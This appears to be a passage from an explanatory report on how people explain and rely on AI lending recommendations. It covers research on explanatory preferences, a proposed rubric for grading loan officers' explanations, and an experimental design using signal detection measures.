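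*A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) makes a similar distinction among the features that philosophers and psychologists value in explanations. Some, such as consistency with the facts, bear on whether an explanation is true, while others, such as simplicity, are reasons to prefer it whether or not it is true. Readers can easily see that an explanation is simple, but they have to look something up to check its consistency with the facts.

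### Contrast with an alternative

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on how people explain things to each other and concluded that they usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. A good answer names a difference between the two.

The invented lending rule from earlier (income − 2 × amount − 5 × job changes, with approval at zero or more) shows how much depends on the comparison. Income and amount are in thousands of dollars:

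| | Income | Amount | Job changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 20 | 2 | −10 | Refuse |
| Borrower A | 40 | 15 | 2 | 0 | Approve |
| Borrower B | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Approve |
| Borrower C | 60 | 12 | 0 | 36 | Approve |

An officer who compares the applicant with Borrower A would say he failed because he asked for too much, while one who compares him with Borrower B would say he failed because he changed jobs. The officers would disagree, but both explanations are true. A comparison helps by ruling out whatever the applicant and the other borrower have in common. It misleads if the officer treats one difference as the full explanation, or if she picks someone like Borrower C, who differs from the applicant in every respect, so she can't tell which difference mattered.

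### Choosing a few causes

When people explain an event, they pick one or two of its many causes. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car crash, only a few paragraphs long, that contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. People favour abnormal causes. They say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals rather than because of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is present at every launch.

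That habit is useful when the abnormal cause is the one worth fixing. It is less useful for explaining a scoring rule, which doesn't weight facts by how unusual they are. Two job changes in a year are rarer than a large loan request, but they lower the applicant's score by only 10 points, while the large request lowers it by 40.

Learning of a second cause can also make people dismiss the first, which psychologists call discounting. For example, a woman may think her new sprinkler wet the lawn, then drop the idea when she hears that it rained, although both could have happened. Discounting is reasonable when she doesn't know whether the sprinkler ran. Likewise, if the officer thinks a missed payment shows carelessness and then learns that the applicant's bank lost the transfer, she has less reason to think him careless.

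But the form lists both the amount and the job changes, so she doesn't have to guess. Each lowers the score, and neither reduces the other's effect. An officer who has already chosen the amount as the explanation may dismiss the job changes, even though removing them would also have brought the score up to zero.

### Simplicity, breadth and fit with belief

People tend to like explanations with few unexplained causes. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo describes experiments in which people explained a patient's two symptoms either by one disease that causes both or by two separate diseases. When the explanations were equally likely, most people chose the single disease. Most chose two diseases only once that explanation was ten times as likely.

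Simplicity is a fair guide to which explanation is true when all the possible causes are about equally rare, because one rare event is more likely than a coincidence of several. But everyday causes are often not rare. A loan applicant might have missed a payment and overdrawn his account. Losing his job would explain both, but perhaps only one applicant in 100 has just lost a job. If one in ten misses a payment while switching banks, one in five overdraws on holiday, and the two are unrelated, then one in 50 does both. That makes the explanation with two causes twice as likely as job loss, but a loan officer would probably still prefer job loss.

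The preference for simple explanations can also distort memory. People who chose the simple explanation when it was unlikely also tended to overstate how common the single disease had been among earlier patients, especially if they explained before recalling. When the researchers stated the probability of each explanation outright, people chose the likelier one, so the bank could easily counter the preference by printing such probabilities beside the question.

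People don't always prefer the simpler explanation, however. Miller describes an experiment in which people had to explain why Fred went to a restaurant. They thought it more likely that he was hungry and had money in his pocket than that he was hungry, although two facts together can't be more likely than one of them alone. An extra detail can make an explanation more convincing even as it makes it less probable.

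People also like explanations that cover many observations. As the category experiments showed, looking for a broad pattern helps when there is one but hinders when the cases are irregular. Missing evidence causes a different problem. In Lombrozo's example, a patient has one abnormal blood result. One disease produces only that abnormality, while another also produces a second abnormality, but the test for the second isn't back yet. People favour the first disease, although a missing result is not evidence against the other.

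Similarly, an officer might attribute a late payment to forgetfulness rather than a lost job, because a lost job would also mean smaller deposits and she hasn't checked the deposits. But that untested prediction is a good reason to take the lost job seriously, since checking the deposits would help show which explanation is right.

Finally, people accept explanations that agree with what they already believe. This helps an experienced loan officer judge applicants, because much of what she believes about lending is true, but it hurts her explanations of the system, which may have learned a rule no lender would endorse. An accurate account of such a rule will sound wrong to her. Zukerman makes the related point that an explanation can be consistent even when it describes how a model's output contradicts accepted knowledge.

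The bank can test some beliefs against its records. Lombrozo reports a formula for how strongly a hypothesis *h* explains an observation *t*:

[P(h | t) − P(h | not t)] / [P(h | t) + P(h | not t)]

The measure of how well *h* explains *t* runs from −1 to 1, and it matched people's judgements in a simple experiment better than rival formulas did. Suppose *t* is a loan default and *h* is two recent job changes. If 45% of defaulters had changed jobs twice, against 15% of borrowers who repaid, the measure is the difference between the two shares divided by their sum, or 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. If the shares were equal, it would be zero, however natural the explanation felt. The measure doesn't show that job changes cause defaults, and the bank can calculate it only for applicants it approved.

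### When people give a scoring rule a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several stances that people take towards the things they explain. They can describe the parts and how they interact, the purpose of the design, or the beliefs and desires behind the behaviour. All three come naturally for a lending system:

| Stance | What the officer might write | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
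| Mechanical | "The amount and the job changes put his score below the cut-off." | It doesn't show whether the rule is sensible. |
| Design | "The bank bought it to reduce defaults." | It fits every refusal, right or wrong. |
| Intentional | "It thinks he's unreliable and wants to protect us." | It credits the rule with a judgement it never made. |

Dennett regarded the intentional stance as a way to predict behaviour, so the officer can test the stance by checking its predictions. If the system wanted to avoid unreliable people, it would not penalise a job change that was a promotion. But the scoring rule deducts five points whether or not the change was a promotion. An officer who attributes goals to the system may therefore assume that it has already considered the promotion, or that it noticed something worrying that she missed, and stop checking.

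Explanations that appeal to a purpose seem to attract people more than they should. Miller cites a study in which people rated explanations of a road accident caused by ice. They preferred the explanation that someone had sprayed water on the road on purpose to the explanations that someone had spilled it or a storm had left it there. Lombrozo reports that adults, even those with scientific training, are more inclined to accept statements like "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize" when they have to answer quickly. These studies concern people and nature, not software, but an officer with 40 applications to process also has to answer quickly and may be inclined to accept such explanations too.

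Explanations that cite a system's goals may work better when the system converses and adapts to what the officer tells it. She should test them the same way, by saying what the supposed goal implies for a new application and then checking what the system does.

### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers two ways to evaluate an AI system's explanation. The first is a goodness checklist, meant for researchers who did not build the system. They judge the explanation on its own, by features such as clarity and precision. The second is a satisfaction scale that users complete after working with the system. The paper defines satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system.

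The researchers began with nine candidate statements for the scale, including that the explanation "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" and is useful to the reader's goals. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which statements were essential. A statement about irrelevant details confused many of them, so the researchers recalculated their results without it. Ratings on the remaining statements tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86, where 1 is the maximum). The scale measures a feeling about the explanation, and this result suggests that it measures that one thing consistently.

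Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control and phone navigation. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with only eight raters, fell just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were also sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as some false statements, so the volunteers could have rated them lower without noticing the errors. A harder test would use false explanations that are detailed and relevant.

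The scale measures what it is defined to measure, and a bank might reasonably use it to find out whether officers can follow the system's explanations. But it would be a mistake to have an officer use it to rate her own explanations. Someone with an illusion of explanatory depth wrongly feels that she understands, and the scale would not detect the error.

### What people prefer, and what they read in

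In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), 698 people each read about one decision by an AI system, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. Overall, they preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, to every contrastive one, and also rated it the most understandable and trustworthy. Miller's conclusions had led many designers to assume that users would instead like contrastive explanations with few causes.

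The refused loan was an exception. People there preferred a counterfactual giving the income and employment that would have secured the loan, and a contrast with a successful applicant. These results count against a general rule that shorter and more contrastive explanations are better, but they don't refute Miller, who was describing how people ask for and select explanations in ordinary life.

People most often explained their rankings with the words "easy", "clear", "relevant", "specific" and "detailed". They left out truth, but they had no way to check it. About a fifth referred to particular facts in the scenario, often to say that a fact mattered or didn't. One wrote that being out of work was the critical problem in the loan scenario and that no other reason mattered. If the bank's graders judge explanations this way, they will reward officers who share their opinions about which facts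 matter.

People also find things in explanations that aren't there. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* had already suggested this:

 participants in this 2023 study were good at interpreting what an explanation stated but struggled to recognise what it left open. Explanations that were easy to understand were also likely to mislead.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people notice when an explanation cannot answer a question. They used a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some of the 316 participants saw how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. Others saw curves showing how the score would change if one fact varied. Everyone answered ten questions, all of which included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". That option was the right answer to six of the questions, but without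 further help, people chose it on only 28.7% of those six with the first display and 16.4% with the curves. They did much better on questions that the displays could answer.

A chatbot reduced the problem by explaining why the display couldn't answer a person's question and offering another explanation that could. When people who had used the chatbot were later tested without it, they recognised 65.7% and 60.6% of the unanswerable questions. In earlier interviews with nine people, giving them more explanations had not reliably corrected their mistakes, and some used the new explanations to confirm what they already thought. Seven of the nine assumed that the facts in the smallest counterfactual had mattered most. An officer who learns that $15,000 would have been enough could make the same assumption.

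These are provided explanations, but they matter for grading because an officer who describes the system will often draw on such a display. Her answer may combine information from the display with her own assumptions, and she will sound equally sure of both. Graders should therefore give credit for "I can't tell" when the information she had wasn't enough for anyone to answer.

In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, and they could open the two documents behind the verdict. They reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the AI's explanation in 51.8%. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. People whose explanation gave reasons opened fewer documents than people whose explanation only restated the verdict, so reading reasons partly replaced looking at the evidence.

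Two findings should concern anyone who grades explanations. People who saw only the restatement rated its usefulness 4.70 out of 7, not far below the 5.12 that others gave an explanation of the verdict. Some participants also trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed all signs of the documents' sources.

### A scoring guide

A better method is to check each claim in the officer's answer separately. The guide below is an untested proposal based on the research above. It suits a question like "Why might refusing him be right, why might it be wrong, and what would have changed the system's recommendation?"

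| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth about the case** | Makes no claim about the applicant, or the main claim is false | Mixes true and false claims, or makes true ones that don't bear on repayment | Makes true claims that bear on repayment |
| **Truth about the system** | Adds nothing to the recommendation, or is false | Names a fact the system used but not its effect | States correctly how a fact affected the score |
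| **Use of evidence** | Cites none | Cites a fact but goes beyond it | Cites facts that support the claim, or says what is unknown |
| **Considered alternative** | None | Mentions that the other decision could be right | Gives a reason for each decision |
| **Valid counterfactual** | None, or the system's decision would not change | Would change the decision, but alters more than necessary | Would change it with about the smallest change that works |

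The bank would try the guide on old applications first, because graders need to know the facts. Take a man with the same details as the refused applicant, whom the bank approved before it had the system. His file shows that he had never missed a payment and that his second job change was a promotion, and he went on to repay. The current system would refuse him. Three officers, who can phone him and run altered applications through the system, answer the question:

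- **Fluent but wrong:** "The applicant shows a clear pattern of instability. Having been dismissed twice in a single year, he cannot be relied upon to honour a long-term commitment, and the system rightly gave most weight to his employment history. Had he changed jobs only once, it would have approved him."
- **Clumsy but correct:** "Rang him, 2nd move was a promotion. Never missed a payment so could be fine. 20k is half his pay tho so might struggle. System takes points off for any move, doesnt know why he moved. Would of said yes to 15k."
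- **Restatement:** "The AI system recommended refusal because the application did not meet the criteria for approval."

| | Fluent but wrong | Clumsy but correct | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth about the case | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Truth about the system | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Use of evidence | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Considered alternative | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Valid counterfactual | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first officer gets one point for citing the job changes, which are on the form, but she made up the dismissals. She is also wrong that employment history counted most, since the amount took off four times as many points. The earlier test of both changes showed that her counterfactual fails and the second officer's works.

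The restatement earns no credit because anyone who had seen the recommendation could have written it without opening the file, though a careless grader might reward it for being true. The first officer's fluent answer may still do more harm. She now believes that the man was dismissed twice and that the system agrees with her about what matters, while the third officer, who wrote the restatement, has learned nothing.

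The bank should keep the five scores separate rather than add them up. An officer who understands applicants but not the system needs different training from one who understands the system but not applicants, and a total would make them look the same. The second and last rows matter most if the purpose is to learn the system, while the other three matter most for a live decision.

When graders score an explanation for truth, they should check what the officer said about the borrower's circumstances and risk, not whether she predicted the outcome correctly. If 20 in 100 such borrowers default, the 80 who repay were also risky, so a borrower's repayment doesn't prove that a warning about him was wrong. Explaining can be useful even when the explanation gets a low truth score. Lombrozo notes that the pupils who learned more about the circulatory system by explaining it often explained it incorrectly.

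### Grading fairly

Graders need the facts about the applicant and the system, but they should be blind to which version of the question the officer answered, who she is and what she decided. A grader who knows that she made the right decision may judge her reasons more generously. Someone should also remove remarks that reveal the version, such as "as the chatbot pointed out".

At least two people should grade each answer independently, and the bank should record how often they agree before they discuss their differences. In *Show me the evidence*, two of the researchers coded all the written comments independently, then compared notes until they fully agreed. This is a sensible way to find themes in comments, but agreement after discussion can't show whether two other people would have chosen the same codes. A bank needs to know that when it compares groups of officers.

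Raw agreement can flatter the graders. Say that two of them record whether each of 100 answers considers an alternative, and each finds one in only ten answers. By chance alone they would agree on 82% of the answers (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 88 answers, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is much less impressive than 88%. They should then rewrite the definition and try again on a new batch of answers.

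Graders are particularly at risk of rewarding length. According to Lombrozo, studies have found that adults prefer longer explanations, that irrelevant neuroscience makes bad explanations of behaviour seem less bad, and that irrelevant mathematics makes research look better. A link between length and score doesn't prove bias, because long answers have room for more true claims and can deserve higher scores. A direct check is to mix in padded copies of a few short answers, with the same claims in twice as many words. If the padded copies score higher than the originals, the graders are rewarding length. A limit of about 80 words would also help, and would save the officers time.

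The graders may also be reading text that the officer didn't write. She can paste the application and the question into a language model and get a well-organised answer. It may earn a high score for its writing, but it isn't evidence of what she thought. The graders can't tell from the style, because some people write smoothly and anyone can ask a model for a clumsy answer. Having some officers explain aloud is safer, as is following the written answer with a question about an altered application, such as "What if he had asked for $17,000?" The second officer should be able to work out that the system would still refuse him. Someone who only pasted an answer would probably struggle, unless she could paste the new question too.

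Language models could also do some of the grading. Xuan and colleagues used one to sort the questions that people asked their chatbot, but treated the results as exploratory because the model might have misclassified some. A bank with thousands of answers to grade could also use a model, and have people grade a random sample to see where its grades differ from theirs and whether it grades the padded copies higher than the originals. Only the counterfactuals need no grader, since the bank can check them with the lending system.

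## Testing whether people reasoned more and decided better

An officer can write an explanation that earns full marks and still follow the system's mistake, so the bank must compare officers who answer its question with officers who do something else to find out whether the question improves decisions. The experiment below is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts, but mainly with explanations given to participants or with puzzles that involve no AI. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to run the experiment than about how it would turn out.

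### Seven groups

The bank would assign officers at random to seven groups, so that only chance could make one group more experienced or cautious than another. All of them see the same kinds of application with the system's recommendation. Before deciding, each group does one of these things:

- **No task:** they decide when they like.
- **Timed delay:** they wait, with the application on screen, for as long as explaining usually takes.
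- **Summary:** they write down what the system recommended and for whom, without reasons.
- **Provided explanation:** they read why the recommendation is right.
- **Why right:** they write why the recommendation is right.
- **Why wrong:** they write why it is wrong.
- **Both:** they write why it might be right and why it might be wrong.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Timed delay with no task | Extra time |
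| Summary with timed delay | Writing about the decision |
| Each explaining group with summary | Explaining, beyond writing |
| Why right with provided explanation | Producing reasons instead of reading them |
| Why right with why wrong | The side explained |
| Both with each one-sided group | Adding the other side |

The delay is necessary because time alone can change answers. According to *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, a person's first response can weaken during a delay while other responses catch up in strength, without any active reasoning. If the only comparison were a condition with no task, the bank could mistake an effect of waiting for an effect of explaining.

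The delay also has to be as long as it takes to write an explanation. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) compared 18 versions of a reasoning test with 3,667 people. The typical person with no extra task spent 93 seconds on the questions, and the typical person who had to justify each answer in writing spent 389. Requiring at least 10 or 20 seconds of thought per question, as many researchers do, brought the total to only 100 or 139 seconds. The bank should time a few officers writing explanations and set the delay to match. Officers who explain both sides should write no more in total than those who explain one, so that they don't also get more time.

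Comparing officers who read explanations with officers who write their own raises two problems. The provided reasons may be better or worse than those officers think of, so the bank could collect explanations from other officers beforehand and give these to the readers. Readers may also skip the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside an AI's explanation. Of those who saw it, 87% failed to follow it. The case was easy and the AI had agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on. An officer who agrees with a refusal also has little reason to read the explanation.

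People also drop out of tedious tasks. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, 1 of the 203 people given no extra task quit before the end, compared with 12 of the 221 who had to justify their answers and 96 of the 297 who had to write eight sentences about a time when careful reasoning had helped them. If impatient people quit, the question will seem to have made those who stayed more careful. The bank should therefore include in its analysis every officer it assigned to a group, even those who leave the box blank.

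None of these comparisons shows whether explaining is the best use of officers' time. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined an alternative in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. Using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, they calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The second person would have to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A bank that can spare five minutes per application for writing could test this alternative by adding an eighth group.

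### Choosing the applications

The experiment must include both right and wrong recommendations. If they were all wrong, a question that made officers reject everything would appear to improve their decisions. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* about the commercial test of AI skills they are developing. Counting only the errors people catch would reward suspicion, so the test must also count the correct statements people wrongly change.

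How often officers agree with the system doesn't by itself show how well they decide either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They could be right in every case if they reject only the wrong advice, or in just a third of cases if all the advice they reject is right.

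The system's recommendations should include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If its only errors were refusals, an officer who approved everybody would catch them all without reading the applications. The bank also needs to know which recommendations were wrong. It can run the system on old loans and see who repaid, though this leaves out applicants the bank refused at the time. Repayment depends partly on luck, so all the groups will look worse at telling good advice from bad than they are, but random assignment keeps this from favouring one of them. A panel of experienced lenders could judge the applications instead.

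### When catching more errors lowers accuracy

Suppose the experiment produced these invented results for one version of the question:

| | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 95% | 88% |
| Followed wrong advice | 70% | 50% |

Officers now reject half of the system's mistakes instead of 30%, but they also reject more of its good advice. The formula for accuracy given earlier, *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*), shows which change matters more. If the system is right 80% of the time, accuracy falls:

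- Without the question: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%
- With the question: 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 80.4%

If the system is right 60% of the time, accuracy rises:

- Without the question: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69%
- With the question: 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 72.8%

The question lowers accuracy by 7 points when the advice is right and raises it by 20 points when the advice is wrong. These effects cancel out when 0.07 × *a* = 0.20 × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of advice that is right. That gives *a* = 0.20 / 0.27, or about 74%. The bank should use the question as it stands only if its system is less accurate than that, assuming that wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally costly.

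For the same reason, the accuracy observed in an experiment can mislead. An experimenter may include many errors to have enough to study. If 40% of the recommendations in the bank's experiment were wrong but only 20% are wrong in its branches, the question would help in the experiment but do harm in the branches. The bank should report *r* and *w* separately, then use them to calculate accuracy for its actual system. This calculation still assumes that officers would treat a more reliable system the same way.

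### Measuring discrimination

Accuracy doesn't show whether the bank's officers became better at telling right advice from wrong or just more sceptical. Signal detection theory separates the two. Under this theory, each recommendation makes a more or less favourable impression on the officer, and she follows it if the impression is favourable enough. Right recommendations make better impressions on average, but some wrong ones make better impressions than some right ones.

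*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", as the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is where the person's cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between them. Berger and colleagues apply both to AI advice, using the rates at which people follow right advice (*r*) and wrong advice (*w*):

d′ = z(r) − z(w)

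c = −½ × [z(r) + z(w)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0, and 95% of it lies below 1.64, so z(0.95) = 1.64. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong follows both equally often and has a *d′* of zero. A negative *c* means that she leans towards accepting advice. In the example:

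| | z(r) | z(w) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the question | 1.64 | 0.52 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| With the question | 1.17 | 0 | 1.17 | −0.59 |

Officers' discrimination between right and wrong advice barely changed, while their criterion moved almost halfway to neutral, so the question mainly made them more sceptical. If *d′* had stayed at 1.12 and officers had become sceptical enough to follow only half of the wrong advice, they would have followed about 87% of the right advice. They actually followed 88%.

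Subtracting the two rates can make a change in the cut-off look like better judgment. The gap between following right and wrong advice grew from 25 points to 38, but officers who accept nearly everything leave little room for a gap, so it can grow just because they become stricter. *d′* allows for this by assuming that officers' impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. The bank could check that assumption by having officers rate how likely each recommendation is to be right, then calculating *d′* at several cut-offs on the scale.

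The bank should also be careful with scores for individual officers. If an officer follows every right recommendation, *r* is 100% and *z* is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction, which adds half a case to the count and one to the total. Suppose an officer follows all 12 right recommendations and all four wrong ones. Her corrected rates are 12.5/13 and 4.5/5, which give a *d′* of 0.49, although she did not distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. With eight of each kind, she would correctly score zero. If the numbers of right and wrong recommendations are unequal, the bank should estimate *d′* from a statistical model of all the officers' decisions together.

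### An experiment that separated the two

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, reported how often people followed right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with an AI that was right about 75% of them. One group saw only its overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation of each verdict:

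| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Decided correctly | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points because people agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. By the formula above, *d′* rose from about 0.31 to 0.38. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display did not help people tell right advice from wrong. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI verdict.

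Participants were given these explanations, so the experiment can't be used to predict the effect of writing one. The bank's invented question had the opposite effect, making officers more sceptical instead of more trusting. In both cases, measuring only accuracy would have missed these effects.

### Signs that people thought harder

Better discrimination wouldn't show that officers had deliberated, since the question might just have drawn their attention to a useful fact. To find out why the question worked, the bank needs a measure of deliberation, and all the available measures have faults.

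**Response time** is the easiest measure to record but also the easiest to misread, because officers who write will take longer even if they think very little. Longer thought also doesn't guarantee better answers. Spillner and colleagues had 283 people predict whether students would complete their degrees or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's advice. People who took less than two seconds over their final answer were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. Hard cases probably took longer, so this doesn't mean that thinking did harm. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) similarly cites a study in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong and still got more of them wrong.

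**Answers before and after reflection** come closer to showing whether people changed their minds. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used the two-response method described earlier, in which people answer a puzzle under time pressure and then again with unlimited time. One puzzle describes an event attended by 1,000 people, mostly IT technicians but including five boxers, and asks whether a strong man there is a boxer or a technician. The description suggests a boxer, but technicians far outnumber boxers, making a technician the better answer. People's first answers to such puzzles were often already correct.

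Earlier researchers had found that correct answers took longer than wrong ones. But as Bago and De Neys point out, response times can't show that people who answered correctly had first thought of the wrong answer and then corrected it.

At the bank, the officer would give an immediate verdict on the recommendation, do her group's task and then decide:

| First answer | Final answer | Possible reason |
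|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Reflection corrected a mistake |
| Right | Right | Her first impression was enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | She didn't reflect, or she defended her first answer |
| Right | Wrong | She talked herself out of a good decision |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when someone's first answer matches the AI's advice, her final answer can't show whether she relied on it. To measure reliance, the bank would have to record the officer's answer before she saw the recommendation, as Spillner and colleagues did with their participants. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, participants switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

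Asking for a first answer can also change the final one. In the same study, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it, perhaps because they had become attached to it. To check for this effect, the bank could ask only half of each group for a first answer and compare the two halves' final decisions. A strict deadline for the first answer would also be hard to set. *Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning training, allowed people three seconds for their first answer to short problems. A loan form takes longer than that to read, and a deadline long enough for reading it would also give officers time to think.

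**A competing memory load** tests whether the question's effect depends on working memory, as Type 2 thinking does by definition. In *Adieu Bias*, people had to remember a pattern of four dots on a three-by-three grid while they gave their first answer, then pick it out from four patterns. The bank could have some officers remember such a pattern while they do their task. It would have to do this in every group, because the load could make anyone decide worse. If explaining reduces how often officers follow wrong advice by 20 percentage points without the load but by only 5 with it, working memory probably contributed to the effect. However, the load could also shrink the effect just by making writing harder. Officers working from home could also photograph the pattern. Isler and Yilmaz prevented photographing by making people press keys with both hands.

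**Alternatives in the written answers** show at least that an officer put another possibility into words, and graders can code them as described earlier. Officers with no writing task give no answers to code, so the bank could wait until after the last decision and then ask everyone what alternatives they had considered. By then, the question can no longer affect the results.

These measures can't distinguish an officer who is examining a recommendation from one who is building a case for it, because both activities take time, use working memory and may involve mentioning an alternative, if only to dismiss it. The bank can learn more by comparing cases where the recommendation was right with cases where it was wrong. If explaining makes officers more confident in both and they rarely change their answers, they are probably rationalising. If their confidence falls mainly when the recommendation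 is wrong, they are more likely to be examining it. If *d′* doesn't change, deliberating has not helped them judge the advice.

### Ratings and prediction tasks can mislead

It would be cheaper to ask officers which version of the question they prefer, or to test whether they can predict the system's recommendations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both shortcuts with photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge a meal to be above a certain fat content. In the real task, other people made that judgement themselves with the AI's advice. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds:

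| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by, in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, in the real task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, even though those explanations left them worse at catching errors. A designer relying on either preference or trust would therefore have chosen the ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can ignore them.

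In a smaller study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking through their decisions made them think harder. The bank therefore can't ask its no-task group to think aloud to see how they reason, because thinking aloud is close to the task it wants to test.

Later evidence also counts against relying on ratings. In their experiment with contrastive explanations, Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much people learned and how competent they felt or how demanding they found the task. People who enjoyed the task more tended to follow slightly more wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did, and argued that ratings of trust can't replace such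 measures. They also found that researchers disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance, which makes results hard to compare. Publishing how many right and wrong recommendations officers followed would let others calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Long series of decisions

When an experiment collects many decisions from each person, people may treat the later cases differently from the early ones. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with an AI's help. Every block of five contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance across the series. Among people who did all 50 in one session, it rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. The time they spent on each biography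 started at about 24 seconds and fell by about 14.

People may have relied on the AI more over time because they got tired, or because they came to trust it as they used it. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues had some people do five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. These people did not rely on the AI less overall, but some found having many sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have refreshed them. The sample was also small, and the cause remains unclear.

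The bank should spread the system's errors through the series, vary the order of applications for each officer and compare early decisions with late ones. If the question helps only on the first ten applications, an average over all 50 would make it look mildly useful throughout. Short sessions on several working days would resemble the job more than 50 applications in an afternoon, but the bank shouldn't assume that short sessions prevent overreliance.

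### Enough cases as well as enough people

Mishra and colleagues had 60 people in each group, who each judged 16 cars. They calculated that this gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.93 percentage points between two groups. The bank's invented question lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points when the system is right 80% of the time. If officers' scores varied as much as the participants' did, detecting that would take about 820 officers per group (60 × (5.93/1.6)²), or more than 5,700 altogether. The 20-point fall in following wrong advice would be much easier to detect.

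A change in *d′* from 1.12 to 1.17 would be even harder to detect. With 60 officers per group, each judging 12 right and four wrong recommendations, the margin of error around the change would be at least 0.3 in either direction. The bank could rule out a large improvement in discrimination but not a small one, and it should report the range instead of saying that nothing changed. Using fewer groups would help, so a bank with 200 officers might keep only the no-task, summary and both-sides groups.

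Adding more officers to a study can't make up for having too few applications. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people hardly differed in underlying accuracy, but the cars varied greatly in difficulty. If people judged an average car correctly 64% of the time, they would be right about 82% of the time on a car one standard deviation easier and about 41% of the time on one that much harder. Part of this variation arose because the AI was wrong about some cars and misled people. Peh and colleagues describe a similar problem in educational testing, where a student's score depends heavily on which tasks she happens to get.

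The bank should give each officer a random selection of applications from a large pool, and its statistical model should allow for differences between applications as well as between officers. If all the officers judged the same four mistaken refusals, and in three of them the applicant's last job change was a promotion, a question that made officers ask about job changes would seem very effective, even if such cases are rare. Testing another thousand officers on the same four refusals would only make the bank more certain of a misleading result.

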